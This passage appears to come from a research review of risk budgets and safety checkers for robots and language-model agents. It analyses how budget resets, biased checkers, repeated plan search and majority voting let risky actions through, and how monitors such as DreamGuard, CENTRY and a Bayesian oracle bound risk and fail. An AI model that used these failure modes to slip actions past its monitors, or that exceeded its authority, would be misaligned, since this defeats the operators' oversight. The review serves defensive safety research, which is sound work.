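Over ten years, a limit of 1% a year allows a total risk of 9.6%, while a limit of 1% a month allows 70%. "A 1% limit" therefore means little unless the operators also state the period and how many times they expect to renew it.

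Renewing the risk budget each period adds up risk in the same way as resetting it at every re-check. Renewal is a legitimate new decision if the people responsible for the agent make it, know the total risk over all the periods they expect, accept that total and are free to refuse. If they approve 1% a year knowing that this could mean nearly 10% over a decade, they have changed what they promise. But if the planner starts a new period whenever it re-plans, restarts or receives another delivery, while its operators still believe that 1% covers everything, it is resetting the budget. Wu, Yin and colleagues likewise say of their tests that a restart must not silently return the count to one, and that restarting the budget without a separate argument loses the lifetime guarantee.

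When a period ends also must not depend on how much risk the agent has used. Otherwise an agent that exhausts its budget early could begin a new period. Even with fixed dates, it could use its whole 1% risk budget on the last step of one year and another 1% on the first step of the next, exposing people nearby to almost 2% risk within two steps. Shorter periods with proportionally smaller limits reduce this problem.

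Risk budgets that renew each period suit failures that permanently disable an agent its owner can replace, such as a delivery robot falling down a flight of stairs. They are much harder to justify for irreparable failures, because with unlimited renewals the total risk can approach 100%. For such failures, operators could fix the number of renewals in advance or make each new budget smaller. If they allow a 0.5% risk in the first year and halve the limit at every renewal, the total risk never exceeds 1%.

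## Whether the recomputed risk can be trusted

An agent with a spending limit always knows how much it has left, but an agent with a risk budget has to estimate it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a rule that caps each transfer at 10 credits with a running budget, which depends on the transfers already made. The running budget is harder to enforce, but the size of each completed transfer is on record. A robot that has crossed a hall safely can't look up whether it ran a 0.4% risk or a 4% risk, so it can only deduct the figure its own model produced.

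The second and fourth views mostly rely on margins fixed before the mission, while the first and third need a new risk figure at every check. A mistake at one check carries over to the next on the third view, but not on the first. For example, a robot following the third view that deducts too little from its risk budget at step 10 still has too much left at step 90.

### When the model errs in one direction

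Random errors partly cancel out over a long mission, but bias recurs at every re-check, as when a model assumes that people won't react to the robot.

A bias that affects all plans equally does limited damage if the agent carries its budget forward. Suppose the checker always reports half the true risk. A robot with a 1% budget for the whole task then runs a true risk of 2%. If it resets its budget and uses the full 1% at every step, it runs a true risk of 2% per step, and its chance of failing within 100 steps is 87%, compared with 63% if the checker were accurate. Under Wang and Gros's rule, which compares each new plan with the old one, a uniform bias affects only the first plan, because a later plan whose reported risk is no higher than the old plan's also has a true risk that is no higher.

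A bias that favours some plans over others does more damage the more often the agent re-plans. Suppose the model underestimates the danger of speed. At each re-check, the robot finds a slightly faster plan that looks as safe as the old one but adds 0.02 percentage points of risk. After 99 such changes, the robot's risk has risen from 1% to about 3%, although every plan passed the check.

Re-planning can itself bias the risk estimate, because an action's risk depends on what the agent does afterwards. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) studies a controller that adjusts a language model's settings during training, where failure means that training becomes unstable. A risk model can learn from earlier runs how often each setting led to failure, but in those runs a different controller made the later choices. When the two controllers behaved very differently, the predicted risks differed from the observed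 failure rates by 10.8 percentage points on average. Training the risk model on the assumption that the new controller would make all the later choices reduced this gap to 5.3 points.

Overall failure rates can hide a bias. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) examines checks on individual fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a message. In one test with a 10% limit on violations, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the check let through every field that an attacker had targeted. Operators who looked only at the overall rate would have thought the check was stricter than necessary.

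### How a search finds the checker's mistakes

A checker can be unbiased over all possible plans and still be wrong about the ones that an agent carries out, because a planner keeps searching until something passes. Suppose the checker wrongly passes a bad plan 5% of the time. A planner that may try three bad plans gets one through with probability

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

and with 20 tries the probability is 64%. Re-planning multiplies the number of tries. A robot that tries three bad plans at each of 20 re-checks gets at least one through 95% of the time.

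These figures assume that the checker's errors on different plans are independent. If all the plans share a flaw that the checker either detects or misses, extra tries add little. But an optimiser searches for plans that are fast and seem safe, and some plans seem safe only because the model leaves something out.

The danger is greatest when good plans are scarce. Let g be the share of proposed plans that are good, and suppose the checker passes all of those and a share f of the bad ones. The share of accepted plans that are bad is then

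(1 − g)f / [g + (1 − g)f].

If the check passes every good proposal and 5% of bad ones, the chance that a passed proposal is bad is about 0.6% when nine in ten proposals are good, but 49% when only one in 20 is. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence that a plan is safe after bad news, when most routes are dangerous, than at the start of the mission.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies a language model that proposed solutions to mathematical problems until one passed an automatic check. Human experts reviewed samples of the accepted answers and found that they were more often wrong when the problem had needed more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated how many errors the check had let through.

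More searching can make the result worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that a language model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts can't reduce the probability that the tests pass a faulty program, so they can't raise accuracy beyond a certain point. When accepting a faulty program did a lot of harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

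### Why the chosen plan looks safer than it is

Choosing the route with the lowest estimated risk also tends to make the robot deduct too little from its risk budget. Suppose 20 routes each carry a true risk of 1%, and the robot estimates each risk from about 2,500 simulated runs. The estimates will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, and the lowest of the 20 will average about 0.63%. If the robot takes that route and deducts 0.63%, it deducts less than two-thirds of the risk it runs. With three routes, the lowest estimate would average 0.83%.

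This is the optimizer's curse, which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) attributes to Smith and Winkler (2006). For the best-looking of K candidates, the average error is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the spread of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 20, κ is 1.87. The 20 routes are the worst case, because they have no real differences and h² is zero.

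The same thing happens with a single candidate that has to pass a limit. If a plan's true risk is 1.2% and the typical error is 0.2 points, the plan passes a 1% limit about 16% of the time. When it passes, its estimated risk averages about 0.9%, so the agent accepts a plan it should have rejected and deducts too little from its risk budget.

A planner can avoid a bias toward underestimating risk by choosing a route with one set of simulations and estimating its risk with a new set. But if the route fails this second check and the planner moves on to the next one, it is selecting again, and the bias can return. To keep the chance of passing any bad plan within 5% over 20 tries, each check can pass a bad plan at most 0.25% of the time. With 100 re-checks of up to 20 plans each, the limit falls to 0.0025%.

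*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing a single try. Its method selects one way of running a series of language models, freezes it, and then tests it for a certificate. If that candidate fails, it gets no certificate, though another might have passed. A robot that re-plans could likewise return to its fallback plan after one failed check, but it would give up many good plans.

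Another remedy is to calibrate the checker on the kinds of actions the planner selects. Hu and colleagues divided their recorded runs into groups, built a controller from all but one group, and replayed it on the group left out. They repeated this for each group, keeping only the decisions that the controller chose. Calibrating on these decisions reduced the average error from 3.9 to 2.2 percentage points, which is still more than twice the delivery robot's whole limit.

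Asking the same checker about a plan several times may not make the result more reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can let through more wrong answers than a single check if the checker accepts most of those answers more than half the time. A bad plan that passes 60% of single checks passes a best-of-three vote 65% of the time and a best-of-eleven vote 75% of the time. Voting removes random errors, which makes the checker's usual verdict more likely to win even when that verdict is wrong.

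### When the risk is a score

Many checks on agents that use a language model to choose actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, score how dangerous an action looks instead of estimating a probability of failure.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes two scores before each action, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. The second affects the decision through an average of all past scores, in which older scores count less, and a plain average of recent ones. The system stops the agent when either the immediate score or a combined score passes a fixed threshold. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs.

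Past scores affect this design's fading average, but they don't use up a risk budget. If the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, a high score has lost 88% of its effect after 20 steps. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using only safe runs, which controls how often the system interrupts a safe run but doesn't limit the probability of harm.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026) gives good reason to track what the agent has already done. It tests safeguards on business tasks in which an action's danger depends on earlier steps. Checking the current action alone made the agents look safe while much of this risk remained. Even a safeguard that read the whole history missed much of the risk unless it worked out what state the earlier actions had left.

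Pan and colleagues come closest to the third view. Their system, Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety, gives each task a budget of 20 cost points and handles each proposed step as follows:

1. It generates 200 possible outputs of the proposed action.
2. It scores each output with a set of rules and a second language model. The rules look at such things as whether the action is irreversible or involves private data.
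3. It averages the worst 5% of the scores, with slightly more weight on the very worst.
4. If this average fits within the remaining budget, the agent takes the step and the system deducts the cost of the actual output.
5. If it doesn't fit, the system rejects the action and asks for another. After about three failed retries, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

Under the rules alone, a routine read-only action uses about 0.4 points of the 20-point risk budget, and a high-risk, irreversible one uses at least 13. The budget therefore has room for one high-risk, irreversible action but not two, whereas resetting it at each step would allow any number of them. About 50 routine actions would also use up the budget.

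Pan and colleagues tested the system on four language models under two kinds of attack. Averaged over the models, the success rate fell from 76.9% to 45.2% for direct attacks and from 48.6% to 29.7% for indirect attacks. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The system needed 2.34 times as much computation, mostly to generate the samples.

### What the carried budget contributed

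The budget of 20 doesn't correspond to any probability of failure. Pan and colleagues tried values from 5 to 10,000 under direct attacks on the same four models and chose 20 as a good compromise between safety and usefulness. That is a reasonable way to tune a safeguard, but it doesn't let operators set a limit such as a 1% chance of failure. The results for direct attacks may also be slightly too favourable, because selection can bias the results for a chosen setting as well as the risk estimate for a chosen plan.

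The system carries cost forward, but it allows each step a small chance of overshooting the budget and doesn't add up these chances across steps. When the average of the worst 5% of costs fits within the remaining budget, the actual cost can still exceed that budget with a probability of up to 5%.

Suppose an action has a 96% chance of using none of the agent's 20-point risk budget and a 4% chance of using 24 points. The average of its worst 5% of outcomes is about 19 points, so it passes. If the 24-point outcome doesn't occur, the system deducts nothing and the agent can take the same gamble again with all 20 points, so the budget effectively resets after each lucky outcome. After ten such steps, the chance that the agent has exceeded its budget is 34%. Real scores reduce this problem because they rate how dangerous an output looks, so the system deducts points for some actions that turn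 out harmless. It still deducts nothing for the worse outputs that the agent might have produced.

Sampling may also miss rare dangers. An output that occurs 0.5% of the time will be missing from all 200 samples in 37% of checks.

Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models.

| Version | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
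|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Full system | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Plain average instead of the worst 5% | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| No budget check | 85.5% | 55.0% |

The last row shows that the budget check matters, but the version in that row has no limit at all. A fixed limit of 20 at every step might have worked just as well as the budget. In a short task, both would lead to nearly the same decisions, because an agent still has almost 19 points left after three routine actions.

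The version with a single sample still carried a budget forward, but it did hardly better than no defence at all. For these agents, carrying the budget forward was of little use without a good estimate of how much risk to deduct from it.

The system also resisted direct attacks almost as well when Pan and colleagues made 10% of the scores wrong at random. The average success rate of these attacks rose from 45.2% to 45.6%, though the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Averaging over many samples should reduce the effect of random errors, but it would not help if the scorer misjudged a certain kind of action every time, because all 200 samples would then have the same error.

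The reported error rates don't settle this either. On another benchmark, with one of the models, the system missed 3.9% of risky cases. The attack success rate on the same test was also 3.9%, so the miss rate seems to describe whole runs, including retries, rather than how often a single check is wrong.

### A guarantee for the next few steps

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) does use probabilities. It proposes a monitor that watches a deployed AI system and attributes the system's risk to three sources: its data, hardware and model. Each source has a maximum acceptable level of risk. The monitor can't observe the true risk levels, so it infers them from the system's behaviour and intervenes when necessary, for example by requiring human approval for some decisions.

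The main guarantee covers a window of T steps. Given everything observed so far, all three risks will stay within their levels throughout the window with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the union bound. In the simplest version, each source at each step gets an equal share of the permitted failure probability,

δ / (3T).

With δ = 5% and a ten-step window, each share is about 0.17%. The monitor's estimates may be wrong by ε, so the estimated probability of a violation must not exceed the share minus ε. If ε is larger than 0.17 percentage points, no estimate is low enough to pass. For a 100-step window, ε has to be below 0.017 percentage points. Banerjee and Raju state that operators have to establish this accuracy for each system, but few risk models for AI systems are likely to be that accurate.

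The guarantee is conditional on the present, so it covers only one window. If the monitor recomputes it at every step, each new window starts with the full 5% again. With equal shares, the risk of a violation at the next step can be as high as 0.5%. Over 100 steps, the total can reach 50% by the union bound, or 39% if violations at different steps are independent. The general version of the theorem allows unequal shares, so a monitor could assign nearly the whole 5% to the next step every time, and a violation within 100 steps would be almost certain. For an operation of known length, operators can avoid this by setting T to that length and keeping the shares fixed.

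Banerjee and Raju also prove results for systems that run indefinitely. Under strong assumptions about how well interventions work, the amount by which the risk ratings exceed their limits stays bounded on average. But these ratings are the monitor's own estimates, so a monitor that consistently underestimates risk could satisfy the theorem even if the true risks were far too high.

### A bound that covers every action at once

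*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses both bias and selection. Its method keeps a list of theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each after every observation. Before each action, it computes the probability of harm under each plausible theory and uses the highest as its bound.

The method ranks theories from most to least probable. It counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the theories ranked above it.

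Suppose the delivery robot gives a 90% probability to a dry floor, 9% to a wet floor and 1% to faulty brakes. Driving fast carries a 0.1% risk of harm if the floor is dry, 2% if it is wet and 30% if the brakes are faulty. The average risk is 0.57%. With α = 5%, the wet floor counts as plausible but the faulty brakes don't, so the bound is 2%. Lowering α to just under 0.5% makes the faulty brakes count too, which raises the bound to 30%.

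The smaller α gives a stronger guarantee. When the true theory is on the list, the inverse of its probability doesn't increase on average as observations come in. Ville's inequality then implies that the theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its starting value. If it started at 10%, it stays at or above 0.5% with probability at least 95%. While it stays there, an α just under 0.5% keeps the true theory among the plausible ones, so the bound is at least as high as the true risk. With α = 5%, the same argument guarantees this with a probability of only about 50%.

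This guarantee holds for all times and all possible actions at once, so the chance that the bound is ever too low doesn't grow with the number of plans the agent proposes. Every check relies on the same event, as with the joint conformal scores of the fourth view.

The bound still applies to one action at a time, and the method compares it with a fixed threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action carried a 10% risk of harm, the chance of harm over 25 steps would be 93%. They tested the method on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options with unknown payoffs, and an unusually high payoff kills it. For comparison, they included a safeguard that was given the true risk of each option. With a 10% threshold, even that safeguard let the agent die often, because it limited the risk of each action but not the total.

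The two can be combined. If the agent deducts each action's risk bound from a budget of 0.5%, and the chance that any bound is ever too low is at most 0.5%, its total risk is at most 1%. But the bounds may be so high that no action fits within the budget. In the game, a safeguard with a very small α rejected almost every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of options with a 50% chance of harm, even though it overestimated the risk of most safer options.

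The proof also requires exact probabilities and a list of theories that includes the true one. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the calculation. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimate. If it has, searching over many plans is dangerous again.

### More turns and more unsafe runs

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to do harm, whichever rule checks it. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, using simulated office and operations tasks. At each turn, a second language model pressed the agent to exceed its authority, and the same model later judged whether the whole run was safe.

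Across 180 scenarios, the number of unsafe runs rose from 78 (43.3%) to 89 (49.4%) when the turn limit was raised from four to ten. It rose from 22 to 28 in 35 scenarios testing whether agents stay reliable over many steps, but stayed at 22 in another 35 testing whether agents drift from their original goal.

The reported p-value for all 180 scenarios is 0.035. If it comes from the usual exact test for paired results, 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and six went the other way. The six illustrate that some of the change is chance, since the same agent can behave differently when it repeats a task. The judge adds more noise. In a separate check, it agreed with human reviewers about 78% of the time, close to the reviewers' 80% agreement with one another.

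The increase is much smaller than a constant risk per turn would produce. At that constant risk, an agent that becomes unsafe in 43.3% of four-turn runs would do so in about 76% of ten-turn runs. The increase is smaller partly because a run ends when the agent gives its final answer, so a higher turn limit doesn't affect agents that finish early. Some scenarios may also be dangerous from the first turn and others hardly dangerous at all.

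The test varied only the number of turns. The agents had no risk budget to carry forward or reset, so the result can't show how much of the extra harm carrying one forward would have prevented.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies runs the same agent with the same checker and varies only whether the budget resets. Pan and colleagues' system would need one small change for this comparison. It now compares each step's estimated cost with 20 minus the cost so far. A second version would always compare it with 20, keeping the same agent, scorer, number of samples and number of retries.

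The version that resets would almost certainly allow more harm because its limit is looser. A fair comparison needs a third version, with a lower fixed limit set so that the agent completes as many tasks as it does with the carried budget. If the carried budget still leads to less harm, the advantage comes from tracking past risk and not just from being stricter.

The tasks should contain several separate dangers and come in different lengths, such as 5, 20 and 80 steps. If the risk budget resets after each observation, the share of failed tasks should keep rising with length, while carrying the budget over should slow or stop the rise. Researchers should judge failure by what happened in the simulated environment, because the checker's own scores would count a harmful action it missed as a success.

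Researchers should also run the comparison in a simulator where they can calculate the true risk of every action, first with exact risks and then with the checker's estimates. If a carried budget works with exact risks but not with estimates, the checker's errors are causing the failure. Without this step, a weak component can hide the effect of the budget rule, as RAMCP's poor search probably did in the maze tests. Researchers should also vary the number of plans the agent may try at each re-check, to show how much of the error comes from selecting among them.

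The size of such a study depends on how rare failure is. It would take about 12,000 missions with each version to distinguish the delivery robot's 1.4% risk after a reset from the 1% its operators accepted. For language-model agents that fail in nearly half their runs, about 1,000 runs per version would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Jia and colleagues found.
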